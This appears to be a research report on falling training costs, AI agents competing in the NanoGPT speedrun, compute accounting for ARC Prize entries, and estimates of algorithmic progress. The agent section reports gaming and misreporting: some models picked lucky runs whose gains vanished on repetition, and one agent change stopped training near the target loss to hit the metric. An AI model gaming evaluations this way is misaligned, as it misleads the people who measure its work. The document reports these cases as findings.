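Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that OpenAI's largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, based on 32 TPUs running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In January 2026, Karpathy's nanochat project reached a higher average score than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests after about three hours of training on eight H100s, for $73. That is a 600-fold reduction in cost, or about 2.5-fold a year. Chips are about six times cheaper per operation, which leaves roughly a hundredfold reduction from algorithms, data and software together.

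Karpathy says many of nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times as many as the contest's models, so many of the contest's methods evidently still work at that size. Gundlach also found similar savings at both sizes, though they were slightly larger for the small model. Neither result comes from a model near frontier scale, where gains that grow with compute may matter more.

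### AI agents in the speedrun

The contest has become a common test of whether AI can do AI research, since a run takes minutes and the score is a single number. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, by Zhao, Magka and colleagues, gave agents the code of one record and asked them to reproduce the next, for 19 records in turn. The agents struggled even when the researchers described the improvement in detail.

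By early 2026, four official records credited an AI agent alongside a human. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but most recent human records were no deeper. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that human contestants had missed for months. None of the teams disclosed how much compute its agent had used or how often it had failed.

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that includes it, called the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice on smaller budgets because it quickly finds the easy gains, but it runs out of ideas before the human does, so the human is the better choice on larger ones.

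To calculate the horizon, METR had to estimate the cost of human progress. It interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records, which had taken 142 hours and produced a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR used 16 hours per 1% at a wage of $150 an hour, and rounded the result to $2,500. This estimate excludes contestants' spending on compute. The two interviewees had each paid only $3,000 to $4,000 for GPU time across all their records, and one said that the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute.

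METR then set six models to work on record 78, at 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days with 32 H100s. Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300, so it gained about 1.3% for that money, the same as a human would have at $2,500 per 1%. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but they had been selecting lucky results, and the gains vanished when METR repeated the runs.

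These dollar values depend heavily on the price of human work. If a 1% speedup by humans costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The speedup the agents achieved is firmer evidence than these values. For up to $10,000, the two best agents made the training 1% to 1.5% faster, as much as one or two typical human records. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs, and METR thinks a better set-up could be much cheaper. But cheaper experiments would probably not have raised the final speedup much, because the agents' progress had slowed.

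The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favorite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of how the CPUs feed text to the GPUs. One rejected change stopped training part of the network when the loss came within 0.001 of the target, which helps a model reach that target but is useless for anything else. Much of the rest was small adjustments to settings.

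Prime Intellect had used far more compute that spring for 10,000 runs in which its agents tried to cut the number of training steps. They worked on a separate track that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. The agents needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. But they built on human work throughout and read other contestants' submissions during the search. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and the agents failed to improve on the baseline.

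That August, the company repeated the exercise without internet access. Prime Intellect ran 18 models 153 times in total, with eight H200s per run. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the human record had meanwhile fallen to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in 8.7 days:

(3,290 − 2,726) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 ÷ 690 ≈ 82%

Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 came second with 2,920 steps, closing 54% of it. Two runs of the same model typically ended up about 50 steps apart after a day, so Fable 5's lead is real, but Opus 5's ten-step lead over Kimi K3 means little.

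Most models came up with similar ideas, but the stronger ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run, even though the cause was sometimes their own programming error. Stronger models repeated experiments that had borderline results and retried failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tried combining changes that had each done harm alone, and found some pairs that helped.

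Agents look much less capable on Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, which gives them about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access. Prime Intellect cites Intology's finding that they recover less than a tenth of the progress humans made in five months.

| Experiment | Budget | Starting point | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, May 2026 | About 14,000 H200-hours over two weeks | Public optimizer entries | 2,930 steps; best human entry 2,990 |
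| METR, July 2026 | Up to $10,000 per model | Record 78 | 1% to 1.5% faster |
| NanoGPT-Bench | About 2.7 days on eight H100s | An earlier record | Under 10% of five months' human progress |
| Prime Intellect, August 2026 | Up to 8.7 days on eight H200s | Tuned baseline of 3,290 steps | 2,726 steps; best human entry 2,600 |

The starting point probably explains much of the difference between Fable 5, which closed 82% of a gap, and the METR agent that gained 1.5%. METR's agents had to improve code that dozens of people had already optimized, while Fable 5 started well behind methods that others had already found. Fable 5 was also newer than any model METR tested.

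Recalling published work could have helped Fable 5 too. When METR started agents from a November 2024 record, Opus 4.7 recalled later improvements by name and applied them. An optimizer can be in a model's training data even if the model has no internet access during the run, and every winning ingredient in the August runs resembled something in the literature. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs. By then agents could rediscover and combine known methods very well, but there was still no evidence that they could invent something like Muon.

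### BabyLM and Parameter Golf

Speedrun contestants all train on the same text and try to use less compute. BabyLM instead limits the amount of text, and in its early rounds entrants could use as much compute as they liked. The organisers of the 2024 round found that entries that used more training FLOP generally scored higher. A team with more compute could train a larger model or make more passes over its 100 million words.

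Compute explained only part of the results. The most successful entry, GPT-BERT, was a single network trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. Teams with more compute may also have been more experienced, and the correlation across entries cannot separate the two effects. Still, the organisers took the result seriously enough to change the rules. In the 2025 round, they limited training to ten passes over the text. That round also introduced a track in which a model learns by interacting with a teacher.

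Parameter Golf limited the size of the finished model as well as the training time. It measured loss in bits per byte of text instead of per token:

bits per byte = (loss per token ÷ ln 2) × (tokens ÷ bytes)

Entrants could choose how to divide text into tokens. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so scoring by loss per token would have rewarded entrants for splitting the text into smaller pieces. The speedrun's target loss of 3.28 is equivalent to about 4.7 bits per token, or about 1.05 bits per byte if a token averages 4.5 bytes.

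The 16-megabyte limit leaves room for fewer than 16 million weights at 8 bits each, or about 25 million at 5 bits. Contestants therefore had the same reason to quantize as the ARC entrants who fit large models onto four L4s. They were scored on the compressed model, so any damage from rounding counted against them. They could also get more computation out of each stored weight by applying the same layer several times, as the Tiny Recursive Model does.

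The file limit was probably a tighter constraint on Parameter Golf entries than compute. Eight H100s running at full speed for ten minutes could train a 25-million-parameter model on about 33 billion tokens, or 1,300 per parameter. The standard speedrun script uses about 80 per parameter. Even at a third of full speed, a Parameter Golf entry could train on more than five times as many tokens per parameter as that script.

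## What the contests have in common: compute the caps do not count

None of the contests counts all the compute behind its scores. Speedrun contestants start from random weights, but they tune their entries over many uncounted trial runs and borrow methods that other people tested with their own compute. BabyLM entrants may train their models with the help of a teacher model. In the ARC Prize and the Mathematical Olympiad, the biggest omission is the compute used to train the base model. Public information is sufficient to estimate that compute for one 2026 ARC entry.

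### A compute account for one ARC entry

The entry is Nguyen and Trinh's best run in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, which scored 56.67 with a pruned Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The capped run took about 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP, counting output tokens but not input tokens.

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took far more. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, Flash-Next trained on about a third as many tokens as its predecessor, Qwen3.7-Plus. The older Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens, a figure listed in *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper about training data. If Qwen3.7-Plus used the same amount, Flash-Next trained on about 12 trillion. It has 6 billion active parameters, so:

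6 × (6 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) ≈ 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP

The token count is the least certain part of this estimate. Alibaba Cloud says Qwen3-Next, an earlier model of similar design, trained on 15 trillion tokens, so 12 trillion is plausible. But if Qwen3.7-Plus trained on 60 trillion tokens, Flash-Next trained on 20 trillion. A range of 10 to 20 trillion tokens gives 3.6 × 10^23 to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.4 to 2.8 million times the compute of the capped run.

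Alibaba also used a lot of compute to choose the design. To settle on a batch size (how much text the model processes before each change to its weights), the company trained a model with 0.89 billion active parameters five times, on 4 trillion tokens each time. That took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Five runs of a larger model to check the learning rate took another 9 × 10^22, and three runs comparing attention designs took about 3 × 10^22. Together, these thirteen runs used roughly half as much compute as the estimate for Flash-Next's own pretraining, and Alibaba describes other experiments as well.

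Even a minor step in making the model used a lot of compute by contest standards. Before switching Flash-Next to a sparser form of attention, Alibaba ran about 2 billion tokens through it to train one small component. At two operations per active parameter per token, that took 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, which exceeds what four L4s could perform in twelve hours at full speed.

The entrants themselves used little compute in comparison. Nguyen and Trinh's 189 scored runs across their three models could have used at most 4 × 10^21 FLOP. They made their synthetic puzzles without GPUs, in 56 hours on 14 CPU workers, and did not use the puzzles to train Flash-Next.

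| Item | FLOP | Multiple of the capped run |
|---|---|---|
| Capped run | 2.6 × 10^17 | 1 |
| 189 scored runs with three models | At most 4 × 10^21 | Up to 15,000 |
| Thirteen of Alibaba's design experiments | 2.2 × 10^23 | About 850,000 |
| Pretraining of the base model | 4.3 × 10^23 | About 1.7 million |

The account has no figure for Flash-Next's post-training, the later stage that prepares a model to reason and follow instructions, or for any teacher models that Alibaba used. Frieder's entry would also need a row for the team's own further training of the model. If we assume this training covered ten billion tokens, it took roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP, which is more compute than a thousand capped runs combined but only about a thousandth of the compute used in pretraining.

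The gap is much smaller in money. At 40% of an H100's top speed, the 4.3 × 10^23 pretraining operations take about 300,000 chip-hours, or $600,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. This is 12,000 times the contest's $50, compared with a gap of 1.7 million times in operations, because the L4s spend most of the session waiting for data from memory and do far fewer operations per dollar. The pretraining estimate is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the compute the contest leaves out is large relative to its budget but smaller than a frontier training run.

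Scores also rose without more pretraining compute for the base models. *ÜberWeb* puts Qwen3-4B, from the family that NVARC used in 2025, at 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the estimate for Flash-Next. The best contest scores still rose from 24% to about 90% in a year. Better model design, post-training, longer reasoning and the contestants' own work probably all contributed.

It is debatable how much of the pretraining compute to count as part of the entry. Alibaba trained the model for general use, and many people share it. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF*, a compressed copy for ordinary computers, was downloaded 4,354 times in a month. Once the weights are public, a new entrant only has to download and run the model, which adds almost no compute. But somebody had to train it first, so a policymaker who asks whether a capability can appear without a large training run should count all of the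 pretraining.

### How distillation passes compute on

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. The student can learn to write the same text as the teacher, as NemoSkills' model did with mathematical solutions. It can also learn the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, by minimising

loss = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

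Here p(t) is the teacher's probability for token t, q(t) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The loss is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.70, "dog" 0.25 and "car" 0.05. Ordinary text would contain only one of these words in that position. The student also learns from the probabilities that "dog" would have been reasonable and "car" unlikely, so it learns more from each token.

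The student saves compute mainly by skipping the search for good answers. A teacher that learned mathematics by reinforcement learning first pretrained on trillions of tokens, then made many failed attempts. The student can train on the successes alone. Training a hypothetical teacher with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating a billion tokens of solutions with it takes 2 × 10^20 FLOP, and training a student with 6 billion active parameters on them takes about 4 × 10^19. Together, these two steps give the student part of the teacher's skill for about 1/25,000 of the compute used to train the teacher.

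A student model learns only what its training examples cover, though, and another model's reasoning may not suit it. Nguyen and Trinh's Qwen3.8-27B scored 15 points lower after training on a larger dataset that included other models' solutions.

### The argument that small budgets are enough

When NVARC led the 2025 contest, NVIDIA called the result a breakthrough in "scalable, economical AGI-style reasoning". Written out in full, the argument that small budgets reach frontier reasoning is roughly this:

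1. An ARC Prize entry runs on about $50 of compute.
2. It scores about as well as the best systems without a cap.
3. The $50 covers the compute that the score depends on.
4. The score measures reasoning in general.
5. Therefore, about $50 of compute is enough for frontier-level reasoning.

The $50 figure is sound, though it is slightly unclear how many tasks it covers. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes it as the budget for 120 tasks, but one session covers 240. The cost per task is therefore very low, either $0.42 or $0.21.

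Whether contest entries match uncapped systems depends on the date and the test. NVARC was well behind uncapped systems within a month of winning. By December 2026 the ARC-AGI-2 winner scored 91.25%, so no uncapped system could be more than nine points ahead. That is partly because the test was nearly saturated and could not measure a large difference in ability. On ARC-AGI-3, where contestants had more room to improve, GPT-6.2 Astra with its provider's adapter scored 27 points above the winner.

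The claim that $50 covers the necessary compute is false for the leading entries, as the account of Flash-Next shows. Entries without pretraining are a better test of what small budgets can do alone. Frieder's entry is more than 50 points ahead of the best-known network trained from scratch, which scored 35.69% on the same leaderboard, according to the report on ARC Prize's results. Case and Danger's AlexNot and the transformer in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* scored much lower still on the public tasks. The two leaderboard entries differ in many other ways, so the 50-point gap does not precisely measure what pretraining contributes, but the gap is hard to explain without pretraining.

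Still, 35.69% is a remarkable score for a network with 76 million parameters. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on the semi-private tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, so on this one benchmark, a tiny network trained from scratch had caught up with leading commercial models from a year earlier. This supports a weaker version of the argument if training the network took little compute and its practice puzzles did not come from a large model, but the network's size alone doesn't establish either condition.

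Pretraining isn't sufficient either. *Continual-ARC* (2026) cites ARC Prize's results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, at three levels of reasoning effort. On the same set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the model solved 16 at low effort, 45 at high and 55 at maximum. The weights were the same each time, so all the improvement came from run-time compute. A run-time cap therefore limits performance even when contestants bring in a model that took a million times as much compute to train as the cap allows.

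### How far capped systems lag behind

The lag between uncapped and capped systems reaching the same score is a more useful measure than the final gap between their scores, especially near the top of a benchmark. The highest verified score on ARC-AGI-2 was 72.9% in February 2026, so the first uncapped system to pass 85% must have done so later. Four capped teams had passed 85% by 4 December, so the lag at that level was at most about ten months.

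Similar limits apply to other scores. IntuitionLabs dates the first verified score above 50% to 5 December 2025, when ARC Prize reported 54% for Poetiq's program. ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score of 62.7% on 3 September 2026.

| Score | Uncapped system | Capped entry | Longest possible lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% on ARC-AGI-2 | Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025 | Nguyen and Trinh's best run, by November 2026 | About 11 months |
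| 85% on ARC-AGI-2 | After the 72.9% record of February 2026 | Four teams, by 4 December 2026 | About 10 months |
| 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Tufa Labs, by 4 December 2026 | About 3 months |

The ARC-AGI-3 figure probably understates the lag, because GPT-6 Astra had to use the standard harness. The lag was longer in mathematics. OpenAI's o3 could solve all the problems from the second AIMO round in March 2025, and capped entries reached the mid-forties on a harder set about a year later.

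Much of the lag on ARC-AGI-2 came from waiting for a suitable model. Alibaba, a Chinese company, published its account of Flash-Next in August 2026, so Frieder's team needed at most about four months to turn the model into an entry that scored 87.22%. If no company had released such a model, better compression and agents would have helped much less. The lag therefore depends on whether developers publish weights as well as on progress in methods.

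### Frontier performance on consumer hardware

The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single high-end gaming card could run open models as good as the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. The group also warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer.

Models from 2026 fit that estimate fairly well. Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 14 gigabytes at four bits per weight, which fits on a gaming card. Alibaba's results, which Unsloth reproduces, compare it with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic flagship from early 2026. Qwen3.8-27B is ahead of Opus 4.6 on four of the nine language tests with a score for both, and Flash-Next is ahead of Opus 4.6 on eight. But Flash-Next's 176 billion parameters, including the lookup tables, take up about 88 gigabytes at four bits, so it needs a workstation or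 a computer with plenty of ordinary memory.

There are reasons to be cautious about these comparisons. Alibaba designed one of the tests itself. For another, a set of programming problems, it corrected faulty tasks and retested the other models, but used Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.6. Opus's largest lead over Qwen3.8-27B, 40.0 to 30.8, is on a broad exam of expert knowledge. A small model may learn to reason well but still have too few parameters to store as many facts as a larger one.

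A model can also run on consumer hardware but be too slow to be useful. *Millie 2* (2026) describes streaming a version of Flash-Next on phones. At four bits, the 6 billion active parameters take up about 3 gigabytes. If a phone read all of them from storage for every token, at 3 gigabytes per second, it would write one token per second. The 21 million tokens of an ARC session would then take about eight months. Keeping often-used experts in memory would help, but generating millions of tokens of reasoning still requires much better hardware than a phone.

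### Narrow systems and benchmark tuning

Even if a system earns its ARC score with little compute, the score may not reflect general reasoning. NVARC's model is an extreme example. Its developers cut the vocabulary to 16 tokens, including the ten colours and a line break, so the model cannot write a sentence.

Contest models may also struggle with unfamiliar puzzles in the same format. Nguyen and Trinh fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.8-27B for ARC, then tested them on 30 synthetic tasks kept out of the training data. With up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, the models solved three to five of the tasks, or 10% to 17%. On the public evaluation inputs, single attempts succeeded 30% to 33% of the time. The difference is only weak evidence of narrow tuning, because the synthetic tasks have larger grids and nobody has checked whether people can solve them.

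The leading 2026 entries start with a general model, but compressing it may damage skills that the contest doesn't test. *Fine-Grained Units, Flat Decisions* (2026) compares three methods that each prune a quarter of the expert capacity of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Scores on school mathematics fell by less than three points, but the score on difficult science questions fell from 57% to between 31% and 35%, where random guessing would get 25%. The score on a programming test fell from 96% to 91%, 49% or zero, depending on the method. Nguyen and Trinh deleted 42% of Flash-Next's experts and chose which to keep with ARC in mind, so the pruned model could be much worse than the original at other work.

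Software built for one benchmark can greatly raise the score without changing the model. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. When Poetiq announced a high score on ARC-AGI-2, an observer objected that the approach might not transfer to practical tasks. According to The Decoder's *the arc benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless ai optimization*, Poetiq replied that the solver is specialised but the larger system behind it is general-purpose. The objection and the reply can both be right. A general method for producing specialised solvers would be valuable, but someone would have to apply it to each new task, and the cost of one ARC run doesn't include that work.

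Training on similar puzzles also raises scores. Gemini 3 Deep Think's training data probably included ARC material, and contestants openly train on similar puzzles. The real puzzles on which Nguyen and Trinh trained NVARC's model included the 120 public evaluation tasks with their answers. Hidden tests prevent a model from simply recalling the answers, but it can still be trained on so many similar rules that a hidden puzzle is no longer very new. Solving such a puzzle is still a real skill, but a narrower one than Chollet set out to measure.

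The launch of ARC-AGI-3 gave some evidence of this. Uncapped systems had already passed 70% on ARC-AGI-2, yet the best commercial model scored 0.51% on the new games. But within six months, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Some low-compute methods also transfer to other problems. Case and Danger adapted AlexNot to rediscover known differential equations from sparse, noisy data in physics, the life sciences and business.

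A narrow system can still matter for policy. A program that was excellent at hacking and useless at everything else could do serious harm. The narrowness of contest systems is evidence against the claim that $50 buys frontier reasoning, but it gives little reassurance about dangerous narrow skills.

Contest methods would help more with some such skills than with others. Chollet and colleagues argue that current AI can reliably automate a task if the training data covers the necessary knowledge and the answers can be verified. ARC puzzles meet both conditions. Much of hacking does too, because an attack on a test machine either works or fails, and a developer can repeat it thousands of times. A pathogen design is harder to verify because checking it takes slow, expensive laboratory work.

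A small group could therefore plausibly have enough compute to specialise an open model for hacking. In the third AIMO round, Yoshihara's team used about 3 × 10^20 FLOP to train gpt-oss-120b further, less than a thousandth of the estimate for Flash-Next's pretraining. But that training improved accuracy by less than a percentage point, because the model was already good at mathematics. If hacking is similar, a group with little compute would gain more from choosing a strong open model and giving it good tools and enough run time than from training it further.

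## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

The contests show what small budgets could do on a few tasks at particular dates. How long other capabilities stay out of reach of such budgets depends on the general rate of algorithmic progress. Estimates of that rate range from about 1.3x to 60x a year, where 3x means the same result takes a third as much training compute as a year earlier. The range is wide partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers measure different things.

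### Curves fitted to published models

For some time the standard figure was roughly 3 times a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well each model predicted two standard collections of text. An ordinary scaling law for such results looks like this:

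loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second and third terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. Ho and colleagues added time to the equation by letting the effective N and D grow at a constant rate each year, so that a newer model performs as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year.

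The 90% confidence interval runs from 2 to 22 months, equivalent to yearly gains of 64-fold and 1.5-fold respectively. The data also can't cleanly separate better methods from bigger budgets, because developers with better methods may have chosen to spend more. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could cut the estimated total gain of about 22,000-fold by roughly a factor of ten. The researchers acknowledge in an article by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that their approach does not measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

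### One scale for many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses such tasks instead. Its difficulty is that a benchmark that separated good models from bad ones in 2021 is too easy a few years later, so no single test covers the whole period. The researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by assuming that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

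Each model has a single capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and gives 50% when capability equals difficulty. The fitted capability is 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 5, GPT-4 would score 3% and GPT-5 would score 85%. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both benchmarks.

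The researchers then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this equation, k measures how much capability rises with extra compute when the methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a recipe but differ in size. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

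So the central estimate is twice that of Ho and colleagues, but it depends on a k measured from only twelve models. The three families gave values from 0.12 to 0.20, and with the same rise in b those would imply 12 and 4.4 times a year. Other choices move the answer as well:

| Method | Fall in training compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
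| k from Llama families, most efficient models | 9× | 3–40× |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Direct count of cheaper models | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

The simplest method is a direct count. For each of ten narrow bands of capability, the researchers found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before, and fitted a line through these models. They regard the results as unreliable because each band has few models, so small accidents of timing can change the estimate a lot. For example, GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out a month apart, and the comparison between them implies a fivefold fall in compute. If that rate held for a year, compute would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

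The main estimate excludes models known to be distilled from others, because the compute behind such a model includes its teacher's. Including them changes the result only from 6 to 5. But companies often don't disclose distillation, and by 2025 many models had probably trained on text written by other models. Some of the measured fall in training compute may therefore be compute that shifted to development, which the estimate doesn't count.

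MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure. At its headline rate of 60 times a year, the compute needed for a given capability halves every two months. Using the median of the fitted slopes instead gives 16 times a year, and the author forecast about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. MIRI is a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

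Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of capability that someone has already reached. It can easily be faster than progress at the frontier, since followers can copy published methods and train on the leaders' outputs. It is also more relevant to judging how soon a small developer can match an older frontier model. Even so, the estimate of 60 is probably too high. Newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. Many also reason at length before answering, so they reach a given score with less training compute partly by using more compute at run time.

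### Taking the improvements out again

None of these estimates shows which improvements reduced the compute needed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues try to find out through ablation experiments, in which they remove one component from a model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss.

Most components had little effect on efficiency. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the signals before each layer's main computation rather than after it. Replacing an older optimizer with the standard one gave a 1.67-fold gain, a better way of encoding token positions gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) gave 1.17-fold. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made a difference of less than 5%.

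The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together with the gain from the transformer itself gives a predicted improvement of 21.7 times over earlier networks, but the measured improvement was 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which would run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't fit the engine. Removing one part from a modern design therefore exaggerates how much that part contributed historically.

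The team couldn't test some improvements, but published estimates suggest further factors of perhaps 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying by these brings the total to about 76, nearly 300 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had found over the same period.

### Why a gain can grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the difference by scale. Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read one token at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens directly. The team trained both kinds at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute C:

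LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

Early transformer design: loss = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^−0.089

The exponents determine how quickly loss falls as compute grows, and the transformer's is steeper. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor of

gain = C^0.33 / 13,000

The 0.33 is 0.089 / 0.067 − 1. If the two exponents were equal it would be zero, and the gain would be the same at every scale. With these exponents, every thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain nearly ten times larger:

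| Training compute | Transformer's loss | LSTM's loss | Extra compute the LSTM needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 4.72 | 5.26 | 14× |
| 10^19 FLOP | 3.43 | 4.02 | 130× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2.73 | 3.23 | 1,300× |

The difference in loss is about half a point in every row, but the compute needed to close it varies, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

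The other large gain came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and showed that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute the old rule wasted. At 10^19 FLOP it wasted essentially none, but at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical for a notable model in 2023, it used 3.7 times as much compute as necessary. Extrapolated to 10^25 FLOP, the formula gives about 46 times as much.

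At the 2023 budget, the team's total gain since the LSTM is about 3,360-fold. This is roughly the product of a 352-fold gain from the move to transformers, 3.7-fold from better balance and 2.6-fold from everything else. The first two make up 88% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. The table above combines them in the transformer's 1,300, because that transformer already has the right balance. At 10^16 FLOP the total gain might be only 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give hardware in a decade. A 20-fold gain over the eleven years is about 1.3 times a year, compared with 2.1 at the larger scale.

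This means that a measured yearly gain can come from larger compute budgets alone. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only increased their budgets from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, the gain over LSTMs would have risen tenfold, according to the table, without any further improvement in algorithms. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the estimate by Ho and colleagues is largely an artefact of this kind. The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models gains 63% a year over LSTMs, but the gain over ordinary transformers is a constant factor of 2, so the growth rate is zero.

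The figure of 3,360, however, relies on a long extrapolation. By the usual formula, the largest transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, around 65,000 times less than the budget at which the team evaluates the gain. Changing the difference between the exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves keep their measured values at 10^16 FLOP. Better settings for the LSTM, which few people have tried to scale up, might also narrow that difference. The total is more sensitive to these uncertainties than the claim that two changes dominate.

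### What a small contest can miss

At the scale of the NanoGPT speedrun's original script, about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, the transformer has a 120-fold advantage over the LSTM on the same curves. Contestants working at that scale would have found the transformer, but they would have underestimated its advantage at the frontier by a factor of ten. They would have missed the Chinchilla correction, because following Kaplan's rule wastes no compute at that scale. Efficiency gains measured in the speedrun, around 1.6 to 1.7 times a year since GPT-2, are therefore a poor guide to how much the same years of research improved efficiency for a company training at 10^25 FLOP.

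This problem affects the ARC Prize and the Mathematical Olympiad less, because the open-weight models contestants use already include the gains that appear only at large scale.

Sanderson and colleagues proposed a similar distinction earlier in 2025. They call an advance compute-dependent if its main benefit comes with large amounts of compute, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale. From published results, they estimate a gain of 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts designs, and class both as compute-dependent. They estimate a gain of about 1.7 times each for rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its numbers, and layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, and class both as compute-independent.

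They then trained small GPT-2 models of two sizes for 50,000 steps and compared each change with an unmodified model. A value below 1 means the change wasted compute:

| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (looks at only some earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (shares stored data to save memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
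| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two rows fit the theory. A researcher who tested sparse attention only on the smaller model would have rejected a method that large models use. The figure of 0.96 must be too low, because that model finished with a lower loss than the unmodified one. It must therefore have reached the target in no more steps than the unmodified model, which makes the gain at least 1.

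The other rows fit badly. The combined gain fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, but it should have held steady if these advances were independent of compute. Two sizes and one short training run are too little to establish a trend. Still, the result raises the opposite concern about contests, that methods which win at small scale may be worth less in a larger model. This isn't always so, since the developers of large models did adopt Muon.

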